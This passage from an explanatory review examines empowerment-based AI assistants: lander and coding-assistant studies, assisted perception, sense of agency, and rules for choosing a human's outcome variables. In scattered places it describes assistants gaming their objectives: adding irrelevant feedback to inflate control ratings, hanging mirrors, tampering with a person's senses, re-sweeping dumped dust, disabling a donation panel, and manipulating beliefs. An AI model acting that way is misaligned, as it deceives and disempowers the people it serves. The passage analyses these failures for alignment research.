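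The same is true of hidden information. If an experimenter added the unlabelled door to ESR's grid, the simulated human would receive the wiring as part of the state and could learn to press the right button at once. The assistant would record 1 bit of control, which overestimates the real woman's control but would be correct for the simulated human, who, unlike her, would get through every time.

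A simulated human that reads the true state at every step cannot be misled about it, so tests with one also cannot reveal side effects that work through a person's beliefs. Heitzig and Potham list strategic manipulation of human beliefs among the possible effects of their own objective.

Two of the experiments gave the simulated human different information from the assistant. In the game of tag, the leader could not see the helpers. The score was the leader's immediate choice, computed from its own network, so it depended only on what the leader could see. The helpers still protected the leader. But Franzmeyer and colleagues did not run a comparison group of helpers with a score based on the full state, so the result does not show whether using the leader's view made a difference. In the bystander study, people saw their goals and the assistant didn't. This tests whether an assistant can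 manage without knowing what people want, but not what happens when people miss something the assistant can see.

Simulation makes it easier to detect when the assistant's score measures the wrong variable, because the experimenter sets the human's reward separately from that score. The helper that blocked the dead end is an example. Most of the grid tests make this failure unlikely, however, because the human's goal is a place and the outcome variable consists largely of positions. A harder test would fill ESR's grid with switches that the human could flip but had no reason to, and check whether the assistant still cleared the path.

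Simulated humans could reveal a perception mismatch if they acted only on a limited view. An experimenter could show the door's wiring to the assistant but hide it from the program simulating the human. One assistant would compute the human's empowerment from the full state, and another from what the human had seen so far. If only the second assistant printed labels, and its human got through the door more often, the experiment would show that the choice of variable matters and by how much. The result would still depend on what the experimenter let the program see and remember, and only observations of real people can show whether those choices were right.

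## Studies with people

At least two teams have tested empowerment-based assistants on people. Du and colleagues built a copilot for a video game, and participants succeeded more often with it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a coding assistant called Empower, which most participants preferred to its rival. Neither team varied what participants could see or what they knew, so the results can't show whether the assistants measured the right variable. More direct evidence comes from research on other kinds of assistance, on the feeling of control, and on how people explore a game.

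### A copilot for a simulated lander

Du and colleagues estimated empowerment in a small grid by simulating 1,000 random runs and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the human and the movable blocks. Counting doesn't work in a game with continuous movement, because almost every run ends in a slightly different state. The other available estimators were too slow for a copilot that learns while a person plays.

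They therefore used variance as a proxy for empowerment. Du and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Start a simulation from the present state.
2. Take random actions for a fixed number of steps and record the final state.
3. Repeat this several times from the same starting state.
4. Flatten the recorded states into one list of numbers and compute its variance.

They used this proxy in Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. From each state they ran ten simulations and recorded the lander's final positions. They multiplied the variance of these positions by 0.001 before adding it to the copilot's reward, but they describe no rescaling of the coordinates. Both coordinates are distances, so the choice of units matters less here than it did for the chair and the thermostat.

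The flattening may cause a different problem. If the list mixes horizontal positions *x* with heights *y*, its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(y)}{2} + \frac{(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}{4}$$

where the bars denote averages. The second term has nothing to do with how widely the simulations spread. If all ten ended at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, the actions would have made no difference, yet the list 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on has a variance of 0.25. A program that followed the description literally would thus reward a centred lander for its height. Du and colleagues did find that the copilot hovered and refused to land when they gave the bonus too much weight. They attribute this to an excessive preference for stability, which is also plausible, since a lander in the air can reach more positions than one on the ground.

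The proxy also assumes that random disturbances are small and equally strong everywhere. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper gave the example of a wheelchair that tries to empower its occupant. Using a pedestrian crossing almost always ends on the other side of the road, while crossing through traffic can end in many different ways, so the higher variance could lead the wheelchair to choose the traffic. Another reviewer asked how the choice of state variables affects the proxy. The published experiments don't examine this.

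The proxy did fairly well in the grid, where it could be compared with counting. In all 100 trials, an assistant using either measure freed a simulated human trapped in the centre. The human then needed an average of 6.7 steps to reach the goal with the proxy and 4.8 with counting. An assistant that inferred the human's goal, treating every square as a candidate, succeeded in only 50% of the trials.

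The proxy measures how manoeuvrable the lander is, which is only part of how much influence the pilot has. In the simulations, the random actions go straight to the thrusters, but in the game, the copilot can replace the pilot's command if it rates the command much worse than the best alternative. The bonus also depends only on the lander's state, so a copilot that ignored the pilot would get the same bonus as one that carried out the pilot's commands if the lander followed the same path.

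### What the copilot achieved

The copilot was also rewarded for landing at the correct site. It couldn't see the site, but it received the pilot's last 20 commands and could learn to guess from them where the pilot was heading. One reviewer therefore saw the method as a mixture of empowerment and goal inference. To isolate the effect of the empowerment bonus, Du and colleagues trained a second copilot on the landing reward alone.

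They first paired the copilots with four flawed simulated pilots. The percentages of successful landings below are averages over ten training runs, using the best copilot for each pilot:

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
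| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The pilot in the first row does nothing, and so has no influence for a copilot to increase. The bonus still raised the landing rate from 5.9% to 9.7%, so part of its benefit may come from making the copilot fly more steadily. The much larger gain for the pilot who often makes mistakes fits the same explanation, although it could also mean that a stable lander gives the pilot time to correct those mistakes.

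Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, after 25 practice rounds. Du and colleagues balanced the order of the copilots across participants because players improve with practice. The average success rate was 17% without the bonus and 33% with it (p < 0.0001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the bonus had no effect). The gain of 16 percentage points is about twice the standard deviation of participants' success rates (9 and 7 points).

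Participants also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreement with "I had sufficient control over the lander's movement" averaged 3.6 without the bonus and 4.7 with it. This difference had a p-value of 0.025 before correction for testing seven statements and 0.175 after. The only clear difference after correction was in agreement that the copilot made parts of the task easier, which averaged 5.55 without the bonus and 6.4 with it. Participants' comments described more stability but less control over the left and right thrusters, a trade-off most of them could use to their advantage.

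These ratings are the closest the study came to measuring perception. Du and colleagues didn't ask participants what they believed about the lander's state, and they showed everyone the same display. They also didn't compare the bonus with one calculated from what a player could distinguish on the screen. In this game the two bonuses might have led to similar behaviour, because the lander's position is visible and essential to the task.

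### A coding assistant that leaves the unpredictable parts

Code editors often suggest the next few lines of a program, but a long suggestion can include a decision the programmer would have made differently. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses predictability to decide where a suggestion should end. Its method, Empower, gives a model the beginning of a finished program, cut off at a random point, and trains it to suggest part of the text that originally followed.

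To decide how much, a language model estimates the probability of each *token*, a word or piece of a word, given the text before it. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of these numbers. Empower learns the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next *i* tokens, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's probability estimate. The threshold η is in bits, and the rule keeps a continuation only while its probability stays above 2^−η.

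Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The running product is 0.83 after four tokens and 0.41 after five. In the simulated tests, η was 0.32, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.80, so the suggestion would end after the fourth token. The programmer would then write the fifth, where more than one continuation was plausible under the model.

For the study with people, the researchers raised η to 4 because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer that setting. This corresponds to a probability of only 1/16, so a training example could include three successive choices, each with a probability of one half under the model. Empower still favors predictable text at this setting, but it leaves fewer decisions to the programmer than the simulated version does.

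The connection with empowerment runs through effective empowerment, which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates with contrastive networks. Empower uses a simpler bound. Let A be the next token the programmer writes, ℓ the text so far, and ℓ⁺ the future text, which stands in for the human's future state. Then

$$I(A;\ell^{+}\mid \ell) = H(A\mid \ell) - H(A\mid \ell^{+},\ell) \le H(A\mid \ell)$$

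The method drops the second entropy and estimates the first from the probability the language model gives to the token actually written. It does not calculate how a token affects the rest of the program. Predictable tokens have low empowerment by this bound, so the assistant takes over writing them.

If the future text includes the token A itself, the second entropy is zero, because the text shows what the programmer wrote. The bound is then exact, but only because the outcome variable contains a record of the action. A programmer's choice between naming a variable "total" or "result" counts as one bit if the two names are equally likely, and so does an even choice between two algorithms, one of which is too slow to be useful. The relevant variable is more likely to be what the program does, how fast it runs or how easy it is to maintain, and a count of unpredictable tokens doesn't distinguish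 choices that affect these from choices of variable name.

The conditioning is also unusual, because the model estimates the probabilities from the code so far, without access to the problem that the code is meant to solve. The programmer has read the problem, so a line that is uncertain given the code alone may be obvious to them. This is the reverse of the unlabelled door, where the assistant had more information than the woman. The resulting error is probably also less harmful, because an assistant that stops too early leaves the programmer some extra typing, whereas one that assumes too much may insert the wrong code.

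### Simulated and human programmers

Empower's training programs came from a language model's attempts at 4,138 competition problems. The researchers then tested three versions of the assistant on 554 other problems, with a language model playing the programmer. This simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and add up to ten tokens of its own, but it couldn't change earlier code. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved with Empower and with the best alternative, which differed from row to row:

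| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower led in every row, although its two-point lead in the fifth is within the margin of error. The alternatives included assistants trained to suggest a fixed number of tokens, which suggests that choosing the stopping point by predictability works better than just keeping suggestions short. According to the paper's abstract, the average gain over a trained baseline was 192%. However, the six gains over training on 20-token suggestions in the published tables range from 31% to 191% and average about 107%.

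In each case, the model that played the programmer had also written the training programs, so Empower had learned what was predictable in the writing of the programmer it would assist. The trained alternatives had the same advantage, so the comparison with them is fair. However, real programmers may find different things obvious.

In the human study, eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Empower, built on Llama-3.1-8B, and the other was the same model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

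Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Eleven rated its suggestions as more relevant, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). These p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in Empower's favour. A two-sided test would double the first to about 0.03.

The researchers also logged what participants did with the suggestions:

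| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants accepted a 31% larger share of Empower's suggestions than of the other assistant's, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, and deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion. But Empower's suggestions were 47% shorter. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted about 22% of the accepted text with Empower and 16% with the other assistant. People may well prefer an assistant that interrupts less often and leaves less text to delete. Such a preference wouldn't show that Empower was better at recognising important decisions.

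Unlike the simulated tests, the human study didn't include trained assistants that stopped after a fixed number of tokens, so it can't separate the effect of stopping at unpredictable text from the effect of making fewer, shorter suggestions. The published results also don't include how many participants solved the problem with each assistant. A difference in success would have been hard to interpret, because participants had already worked on the same problem for 25 minutes before they used the first assistant.

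Like the lander study, this one neither varied nor directly measured perception. It would have been useful to ask participants which choices in their programs mattered to them and check whether Empower stopped at those choices. Each participant also worked alone, so the study could not reveal the harm to bystanders that *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* found in simulations.

### Changing what people see

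*Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) helps people whose goals the assistant doesn't know by changing what they see, rather than their actions, so that they form more accurate beliefs about the current state. This requires a model of how the person turns observations into beliefs, which AvE and Empower lack.

Let *b*(*s*) be the probability that the assistant gives to state *s*, and let *b*_H(*s*) be the probability that it expects the human to give to *s* after seeing a certain observation. The assistant chooses the observation that minimises the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between them:

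$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, b_H) = \sum_s b(s)\log_2\frac{b(s)}{b_H(s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of beliefs match. At the unlabelled door, the assistant is certain of the wiring and the woman thinks both possibilities are equally likely, so the divergence is 1 bit. Printing the labels reduces it to zero, so this assistant would print them even without knowing whether she wants the door open or locked.

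However, the formula doesn't account for whether a fact matters. If the woman also didn't know which of eight equally likely speeds a fan was running at, telling her would reduce the divergence by 3 bits. An assistant that could send only one message would report the fan speed and leave the buttons unlabelled. Modelling a person's beliefs therefore helps with the conditioning variable, but the assistant still needs to know which parts of the state are relevant.

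To learn how a particular person forms beliefs, the assistant watches them perform a task and afterwards finds out what they were trying to do. It then looks for the way of interpreting observations that makes the most sense of their actions. If someone steered skilfully, but as if they were somewhere else, the most likely explanation is that they were mistaken about their location. The method therefore uses known goals during training, but not when it later assists with a new task.

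Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people, who each performed four tasks. One task comes close to the comparison missing from the empowerment studies. In it, participants had to reach a goal in a five-by-five grid without seeing where they were. At each step they read about one object in front of them and looked for it on a map. The map showed some objects that appeared in several places, such as plants, and some that appeared in only one place, but it left out other unique objects.

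The assistant had the location of every object. One version assumed that participants did too, so it often mentioned unique objects missing from their map. A second version learned from participants' movements that they couldn't use those objects, so it mentioned unique objects that were on their map. Participants approached the goal significantly faster with the second version than without assistance (p < 0.01). On the seven-point scale, agreement that the guidance was often helpful averaged 6.00 without assistance, 5.50 with the first version and 6.92 with the second.

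People therefore judged an assistant that assumed they knew what it knew to be no more helpful than unselected information. The version that learned what they knew was always tested last, because it needed data from the earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of its advantage. Reddy and colleagues argue against this because performance was fairly steady before the switch to this version and then improved abruptly.

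In a second task, participants drove a car in a video game whose picture froze for five time steps out of every ten. The assistant replaced the frozen picture with a prediction of the current one. Participants drove better with this help (p < 0.001), and their agreement that they could anticipate the consequences of their steering rose from 2.25 to 4.17. The steering worked the same way with or without the assistant, so the predictions would not have directly raised an empowerment score calculated from the car's true state, though they could have raised it by helping drivers reach better positions.

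The gain was smaller when participants had to recognise handwritten digits from one row of pixels at a time. Average accuracy was 74.2% when the assistant chose the order of the rows and 71.7% when the order was random.

The fourth task used Lunar Lander again, but participants only had to keep the craft level. They tended to react too late to small tilts, and the assistant learned to exaggerate the tilt on the indicator. The average tilt fell (p < 0.05), and participants found it easier to tell when the lander was tilted, but they did not report being significantly better at straightening it. Unlike the accurate labels for the door, the exaggerated reading was false and could mislead a participant who had learned to compensate for their own bias or who needed the exact angle for another purpose.

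Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe participants' beliefs, so they can't be sure that better beliefs caused the better performance. They could check this only with a simulated person, who had to navigate a house using descriptions of nearby objects. The assistant raised the success rate from 73% to 100% and cut the number of steps from 71 to 39. The simulated person also gave the true location a higher probability.

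### Having control and feeling in control

Researchers can ask people how much control they feel or infer it from their behaviour. Psychologists call this feeling the *sense of agency*. Experiments with automation suggest that it doesn't reliably match actual control, so an assistant may not be able to use it to check an empowerment estimate.

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019), a review, describes a 2012 flight simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues. When an alarm warned of a conflict with another aircraft, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had succeeded. The experiment had four levels of automation, which differed in how much of this procedure the system took over.

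Participants estimated the time between pressing the button and seeing the message. People tend to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when they feel they caused the effect, a tendency psychologists call *intentional binding*. The estimates grew longer as automation increased, a sign of weaker binding. In this study, the feeling of control fell along with the person's actual role, as it should if it is a good guide to that role.

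*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports a different pattern in a tracking task. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while a system helped them to varying degrees. Their sense of agency rose with the level of automation and declined only when it exceeded 90%. Automation also affected how well they tracked the target, and they may have taken credit for good tracking that was partly the system's work.

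Automation could make a person feel more in control of the cursor while greatly reducing their influence over it. The formula for a noisy signal can illustrate the size of such a reduction, though the numbers here are hypothetical because Ueda and colleagues didn't measure empowerment. Suppose that, without automation, the joystick's effect on the cursor has a variance 100 times that of the noise. The person's influence is then ½ log₂ 101, or about 3.33 bits. If automation reduces the effect to a tenth of its former size, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and the influence drops to half a bit.

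This doesn't necessarily make the feeling wrong. Someone who wants the cursor on the target succeeds more often with the system's help, much as the pilots in AvE landed more often with less control of their thrusters. The feeling may reflect success at the task, which is closer to the relevant variable than the number of cursor positions a person could produce. The feeling would be misleading if the person wanted to move the cursor somewhere else and found that the system prevented it.

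Having more options can also strengthen people's sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of how people interact with automated systems, describes an experiment that varied the number of actions open to participants. Their sense of agency was weakest with one action, stronger with a moderate number and strongest with the most. This trend is consistent with empowerment, but the experiment varied the number of actions, whereas empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes. If a panel had eight buttons that all did the same thing, a person might feel in control of it until they tried a few.

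Feedback that is irrelevant to the task can have a similar effect. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (2022), people shared control of an object with an automated system. They felt more in control when the object also responded to their actions in a way that had no bearing on the task. An assistant trained to raise people's ratings of control could exploit this by adding clicks, flashes or movements after every command. It would then repeat the mistake of the assistant that preferred the fan, except that its measure would come from a questionnaire instead of a simulator's state.

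*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (2023) found that a system's reliability affects how much control its operators feel and how acceptable they find the system. A person's rating of control may therefore reflect their success and their trust in the machine as well as their actual influence. Even if the higher control ratings for Du and colleagues' copilot were not due to chance, they could have come from any of these.

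### Which possibilities guide people's choices

Researchers can observe which possibilities people pursue when nobody sets them a goal, instead of asking them how they feel. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine two elements at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and players can keep using whatever they create. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

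Brändle and colleagues asked whether people explore with foresight or only stumble on good options. They defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help create in one further combination. For example, "human" can help create 83 others, while "alien" can help create one. This measure counts possible results rather than calculating a channel capacity in bits, and it treats every new element as equally valuable.

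Players can't see the list of working combinations, so Brändle and colleagues also estimated what a player might expect from the meanings of the words. They represented each element by numbers that reflect how English Wikipedia articles use its name. Two neural networks then predicted whether a combination *c* would work and which element *e* it would produce. The predicted value of a combination was

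$$V(c) = P(\text{success}\mid c)\sum_e P(e\mid c)\,N(e)$$

where *N*(*e*) is the number of elements that *e* can help to create. A combination with a 50% chance of working, and certain to produce "human" if it does, would have a value of 0.5 × 83, or 41.5. The networks learned from part of the game's true list, but Brändle and colleagues used only their predictions for combinations outside the part they had learned from. The resulting empowerment values had a correlation of 0.83 with the true ones.

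They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen instead. Predicted empowerment helped explain the choices, with a regression coefficient of 0.38. A preference for elements the player had rarely used, which they call uncertainty-guided exploration, had a coefficient of 0.22. The tendency to reuse recent elements was also a strong predictor, partly because the game leaves them on the screen after a failed attempt. Adding this tendency to the model did not remove the effect of empowerment.

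Combinations that fail can't empower anyone, so players might have been looking only for ones that work. To test this, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures. Empowerment, now calculated from the game's true list, still predicted the choices, but its coefficient was just 0.08. Players also tended to keep playing after creating elements with many uses. Recent success by itself made them more likely to stop, perhaps because people like to stop after a success.

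A further experiment separated what the game allowed from what players could recognise. In one version, 97 people played with meaningful names and pictures. In the other, 98 played with the same combinations but with scrambled pictures and names such as "Fold" and "Vode". The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the first version and −0.05 in the second, where only the preference for rarely used elements still had a positive effect. Players found 89 elements on average with meaningful names and about 28 without them.

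As with the unlabelled door, an assistant that calculated empowerment from the game's rules would give each element the same score in both versions, although players could recognise the promising ones in only one of them. The experiment therefore supports conditioning on what a person knows, at least for predicting their behaviour. It doesn't directly test the outcome variable, because Brändle and colleagues didn't compare a count of all new elements with a count of those a player found interesting.

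Their results also come from a game whose main attraction is discovering things, and in the two smaller versions they paid participants for each new element. A player might instead want to make one particular thing. Brändle and colleagues mention that someone aiming for a solar cell would probably take a different path from someone aiming for chicken soup, and they leave it to later work to find out how many players had such goals.

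## Proposed rules for choosing the human's variables

An assistant for someone playing Little Alchemy 2 could measure the player's control over every element in the game, over the elements the player finds interesting, or only over progress towards a solar cell. Somebody has to settle this before the assistant can compute anything. In most published methods, the programmer settles it by deciding what the simulator stores, which may be good enough for a small grid. But a household assistant will meet people and objects that its programmer never considered, so it needs a rule. Five questions are useful for judging one:

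- Does the rule ignore differences that don't matter to the person?
- Does it count outcomes that matter to the person but that they will never observe?
- Does it give the same answer when a programmer relabels the states?
- Does it work without inferring the person's preferences, as empowerment was supposed to?
- Does it still work when the assistant can change the things the rule depends on?

Relabelling differs from adding or removing detail. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes descriptions that only rename the states of the world from abstractions, which may merge states. A rule's result may reasonably change when a programmer adds details, but a rule that rewards people for control over every added detail fails the first question.

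None of the six candidates below passes on every count.

| What the outcome variable records | Ignores irrelevant differences | Counts unseen stakes | Survives relabelling | Avoids inferring preferences | Resists change by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals reaching the physical senses | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Differences the person can notice | Partly | No | Yes | Mostly | No |
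| The full state | No | Yes, if the model includes them | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Features learned from the person | Yes, with good data | Only if the data reveal them | Depends on the method | No | Partly, if learned beforehand |
| Several variables combined | Partly | Yes, if one of the variables does | Not if copies count twice | Depends on the variables and weights | Partly |
| A list of possible goals | Depends on the list | Yes, if the list includes them | Yes | For individuals, but not for people in general | Partly |

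### What people sense and what they notice

The oldest candidate rule is to use the human's physical senses. Klyubin and colleagues used an agent's own sensors from the start, including in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). This rule is attractive for an assistant because the necessary facts are fairly easy to establish. An optician can measure how much detail someone's eyes resolve without asking what they like to look at, and the result doesn't depend on what a programmer put into a simulator.

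A rule that counts every signal reaching a person's eyes and ears includes far more than people use. It gives credit for slightly changing the shadows on a wall, but none for a donation whose effects the person never sees. It also gives the assistant easy ways to raise the score without helping anybody. The blogger Jacob Cannell points out in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that a command that repeats whatever one types nearly maximises this kind of empowerment in a text-based world. A mirror has a similar effect in a three-dimensional world, so an assistant could score well by hanging mirrors in every room.

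The assistant might also tamper with a person's senses. A designer could try to prevent this by fixing the outcome variable to a woman's eyesight as it was when the assistant arrived. But if she had cataracts then, removing them would earn the assistant no credit, and the rule wouldn't stop it from using the mirrors.

A narrower rule counts only the differences a person can notice, so it treats fan speeds that sound alike as the same. Researchers can investigate such differences by collecting similarity judgments. *What Matters to You?* (2023), which is about robots with cameras, compares a robot's representation of image sequences with a person's by asking which of two sequences is more like a third. The two representations match if they lead to the same answers. These questions aren't about what the person wants, but the answers may still depend on it. Someone worried about spills may compare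 two recordings of a robot carrying coffee mainly by the angle of the cup.

Grouping outcomes by whether the human can tell them apart can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose a fan has five speeds, and a listener can't tell neighbouring speeds apart but can distinguish all other pairs. Speeds 1 and 2 sound the same, and so do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 don't. If the assistant merged every pair that sounds the same, all five speeds would end up in one group, which gives 0 bits. Yet the listener can reliably distinguish speeds 1, 3 and 5, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Modelling hearing as a noisy channel avoids the contradiction, but the designer then has to decide how noisy the channel is.

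Even with a good model of hearing, a man's score under this rule includes his control over fan noise he doesn't mind but not his choice of charity. An assistant could raise his score by training him to hear finer differences between fans.

### The full state

To deal with mirrors and echoes, Cannell prefers to measure control over future states of the world instead of future observations. A mirror changes what a person sees but little else, so it adds little to this score. The full state also includes the donation, and using the full state doesn't require knowing what anybody wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also measures control over future states.

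No assistant has the full state, however. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, say that a state describing the world down to its atoms would be neither fully observable nor useful. In practice, the full state means whatever the model contains, so people get credit for controlling any irrelevant detail a designer includes.

Echoes can also return in another form. A commenter on Cannell's essay imagined an assistant that forces a person to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts everything the person does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Different actions lead to different futures, so the channel capacity is enormous, but the person has no practical way to choose a future they would like. If the encryption key is secret, this is like the unlabelled door but with many more buttons, and conditioning on what the person knows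 would lower the score. If the person knows the key but can't do the calculation in their head, the score would stay high.

### Learning which features matter

Bobu and colleagues separate what a person observes from how the person represents it. In world state *s*, the human receives observations o_H, and the robot receives observations o_R through different sensors. The human then forms a representation φ_H(o_H) that keeps what matters for the task. For a robot carrying a coffee mug, this might include the mug's angle and its distance from the person's belongings. The observations o_H correspond to the perceived variable, and φ_H(o_H) is close to the relevant variable.

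They propose that robots should learn a representation φ_R that matches the human's. It should capture everything relevant to the task, leave out the rest, demand little human effort and be easy to explain. They score the match as follows:

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \big\|F^\top \phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R) - \phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H)\big\|^2 - \lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R)$$

The bold letters stand for sequences of states and observations. F is a set of weights that reconstructs the human's features by scaling and adding the robot's. The first term penalises the reconstruction error, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each dimension of the robot's representation. A robot therefore scores best with a short list of features from which F can still reconstruct the human's.

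Learned features are the candidate most likely to leave out the fan. Learning them also doesn't require a full account of someone's preferences. An assistant can learn that the colour of the light matters to a man without learning which colour he wants, and then let him choose it. Bobu and colleagues illustrate the danger of a poor set of features with a cleaning robot that represents only how much dust it has collected, so its best strategy is to tip the dust out and sweep it up again.

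Evidence about which features matter is harder to find. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a method that learns one set of features from recordings of many users, without labels of their preferences. According to the paper, such recordings don't specify which features to preserve. The method therefore trains a network to predict how the state will change in the next step, which favors features that help predict change, whether or not anybody cares about them. It uses preferences afterwards, when it fits a separate reward for each group of similar users.

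*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) instead uses people's preferences to shape the visual features. This seems more likely to capture the relevant variable, but it gives up the aim of doing without preferences. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) suggests how much there is to learn with the example of a coffee-making robot, which may need to represent the coffee's brand and flavour as well as the cup's position.

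*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that agreement on how to represent a situation must come before agreement on values, because people can't compare or contest a value judgment until they understand the state it concerns. That order is reasonable for a discussion between people, but it is harder to follow when a machine learns from data, because the machine needs some information about values to decide which parts of the state to represent.

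A smaller weakness of the matching score is that, like variance, it depends on units. If the robot leaves out a temperature and a programmer then converts it from degrees to tenths of a degree, the squared error grows by a factor of 100, so with the same λ the robot may now include the temperature.

The human's representation also depends only on what the human has observed. If a bank loses the man's donation and he never finds out, he will still represent the money as having arrived. An assistant that measured his control over φ_H would score just as well as if the charity had received the money.

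Finally, the assistant influences the behaviour it learns from. If it disconnected the donation panel years ago, its recent records contain no donations and no sign that he cared about them. It could use only data from before it arrived, but then it would miss any later change in what he cares about.

### Combining several variables

A designer who doesn't trust any single variable could compute empowerment over several and combine the results. This is a sensible hedge, and in the three-panel example it gives a reasonable compromise. The lamp, which the man can see and cares about somewhat, scores highest on both the average and the worst case over the assistant's state, the perceived variable and the relevant variable. But if the designer leaves out the relevant variable, which the assistant doesn't know, the fan and the lamp tie on average and the donation comes last.

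An average also depends on which variables it includes. If the same variable appears twice under different names, it counts twice. A variable with thousands of possible values can contribute many more bits than one with only two, even if the two-valued variable is whether a patient receives their medicine.

Ranking options by their worst case has the opposite weakness. If the list includes something the person can never influence, such as tomorrow's weather, every option has a worst case of 0 bits and the assistant can't rank them. It could instead measure how far each option falls short of the best option for each variable, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Every option's shortfall for the weather is zero, so the weather no longer affects the choice. But variables divided into many values can produce the largest shortfalls, so the assistant would choose a fan with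 64 speeds and 64 buttons over the lamp.

### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average over goals instead of over descriptions of the outcome. They were studying whether AI systems would tend to seek power for themselves, but an assistant could apply their measure, which they call POWER, to a person. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives each state a number. V*_R(s, γ) is the total reward an agent can expect from state *s* if it pursues the goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted by γ. For a probability distribution 𝒟 over reward functions,

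$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the agent can move to any of *k* states and stay there. It will choose the one with the highest reward, which averages *k*/(*k* + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 in a dead end and 2/3 with a choice of two states.

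POWER has a clearer meaning than channel capacity, because it measures how well the agent can do for a goal drawn from a given distribution. It also avoids some odd results that channel capacity produces. Turner and colleagues describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, however long the horizon gets. In another example, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. POWER is higher for that state because it counts rewards along the way. Turner and colleagues add that measuring empowerment over whole trajectories might correct such cases.

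However, the result now depends on the choice of the reward distribution 𝒟, as it did on the choice of outcome variable. If every state's reward is independent, a choice of eight fan speeds has a POWER of 8/9 and a choice of four charities has 4/5, so the fan choice ranks higher. If states that differ only in fan speed always have the same reward, the fan choice's POWER drops to 1/2. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. A distribution that rewards only one state gives that state maximum POWER, even if it is a dead end.

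They respond by starting from any distribution and counting the ways to permute which states receive which rewards. If the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, at least as many permutations give the first state more POWER as give it less. This is useful to someone who knows nothing about the goals. But they note in a footnote that the count treats all permutations alike, although some may be more likely in practice. For example, swapping the rewards for charities with those for fan speeds describes a man who doesn't care which charity gets his money but cares strongly about the fan's speed.

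Moving to a state with more POWER also isn't always the better choice for most goals. In one example, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Yet the second move is the best choice with probability 2/3 under random rewards, because the first is usually a detour.

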